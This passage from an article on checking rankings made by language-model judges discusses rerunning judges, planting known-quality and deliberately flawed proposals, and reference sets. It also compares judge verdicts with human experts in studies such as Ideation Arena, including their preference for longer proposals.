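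Simulating whole tournaments from the fitted strengths, with the same pairing rules, avoids that limitation. Hamilton and Tawn's bootstrap correction also requires the details of the scheduling algorithm. In their simulations, the correction removed most of the bias in the strengths.

*Ideation Arena* also tests whether its ranking depends on particular voters or topics. Rankings from a random half of the human experts had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking over 200 trials, and leaving out one research area at a time gave a correlation of 0.998. The voter test can't be run on a tournament with a single judge.

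### Why asking the same judge again adds little

In Pollitt's trial, several teachers saw each portfolio, which limited the effect of any one teacher's odd preference. When one model judges every match, its preferences affect every rerun, so agreement between reruns shows that the judge is consistent but not that its ranking is correct.

Suppose a candidate's score in one run is the sum of its real quality, the judge's fixed preferences and luck, and that these three are independent and have equal variance. Scores from two runs then correlate at 0.67, and scores from a single run correlate with quality at 0.58. Averaging ten runs removes most of the luck, so two such averages correlate at 0.95. However, their correlation with quality rises only to 0.69, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.71.

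Using a judge from another developer is a better test, because the two models may not share the same preferences. The test still isn't fully independent, since frontier models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

### Planting candidates of known quality

A team can also add candidates whose quality it already knows and see where they finish. Pollitt's method was tested in a similar way before the 2009 trial. Six researchers compared twenty portfolios that an earlier project had ranked, and the new ranking correlated at 0.89 with the old one.

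To test a ranking of research proposals, a team could add five good proposals to the pool, along with a copy of each that has a serious flaw, such as an experiment that can't test the hypothesis. If the judge chose at random, all five originals would finish above all five flawed copies in only one of 252 tournaments on average. The copies should match the originals in length and style, because otherwise the judge may prefer the originals for those qualities and miss the flaws. The originals shouldn't be well-known published work, which the judge may recognise. The flaws should be about as subtle as the differences that matter in the real pool, since a judge that can spot an absurd proposal may still be unable to choose between two plausible ones.

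Entering two identical copies of a candidate in the tournament tests the ranking's reliability. Because the copies have the same quality, any gap between their final places comes from the schedule, the presentation order or randomness in the judge's verdicts.

Verhavert and colleagues go further and use the known works as the only opponents. They first rank a reference set with largely random pairs and fix its strengths. Each new work is then compared with reference works close to its estimated strength. Because the reference strengths are fixed, a lucky early win can't raise them and stretch the scale. In a real assessment and a simulation, the method needed fewer comparisons without losing accuracy or increasing the spread. The reference set also provides a fixed standard, which could reveal that a whole batch of new candidates is poor. Building it requires a full tournament, so the method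 is mainly worthwhile for teams that rank similar outputs repeatedly.

### Comparisons with human experts

Si and colleagues' study of research ideas shows how different a judge's shortlist can be from a person's. One of the researchers chose the 49 best ideas by hand from those the model had generated. Only 17 of these were also among the judge's top choices.

Two unrelated selections from about 200 ideas per topic would share only about two ideas, so the judge and the researcher agreed more than chance would explain. But the comparison relies on one person's opinion, so it can't show whose choices were better. Si and colleagues still conclude that language models can't yet reliably evaluate ideas. Their 2024 judge could usually tell accepted papers from rejected ones, but that did not guarantee it would shortlist the ideas an expert would choose.

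In *SABER-MATH*, Georgiev and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they compared their finished ranking with human judgments. The ranking agreed with people on roughly three pairs in four, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. Testing the finished ranking covers errors from the schedule and the scoring as well as the judge. But when people disagree this often, the test can't distinguish a good ranking from an excellent one.

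*Ideation Arena* reports the largest comparison of model judges with human experts on research ideas. In the main study, 105 computer science researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on pairs of proposals without knowing which system had written them. Fourteen models, all released by the end of 2025, then judged the same pairs. A model got half credit when the experts had called a tie.

| Criterion | Weakest judge | Best judge | Random guessing |
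|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 59.5% | 72.6% | 50.6% |
| Novelty | 60.0% | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| Feasibility | 54.9% | 64.6% | 51.7% |
| Significance | 56.3% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Specificity | 58.8% | 69.3% | 51.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best on every criterion except specificity, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet was slightly ahead. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where only three judges exceeded 60 percent. A tournament with judges like these may therefore favour detailed proposals that wouldn't work.

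The experts also disagreed with each other. Their pairwise agreement on overall quality was 56.8 percent, which is lower than the best judge's figure, but the two figures probably measure different things. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 for the experts. With only two equally common verdicts, 56.8 percent agreement would give an alpha of only about 0.14. The experts' figure therefore probably counts exact matches among several possible verdicts, including ties, which is a stricter test than the one the judges faced.

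Expert votes are also an imperfect standard. When two systems had similar ratings, the experts preferred the longer proposal in 52.8 to 58.7 percent of matches, depending on the criterion. The judges did so in 50.9 to 62.0 percent of decided matches. A judge that shares the experts' preference for length will agree with them more often, whether or not the longer proposals are better. Correcting the expert rankings for length changed them noticeably, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 between the corrected and original rankings.

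*Ideation Arena* also compared the proposals with the papers that researchers had written from the same literature. Systems whose proposals were closer to the real papers did not rank higher, with a correlation of −0.04 for overall quality. Similarity to the published paper therefore can't replace expert votes, but this result doesn't discredit the ranking, since a good idea can differ from the published one.

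All of these comparisons concern proposals that nobody has carried out. Si and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which researchers turn the ideas into full projects and compare the results with the original scores.
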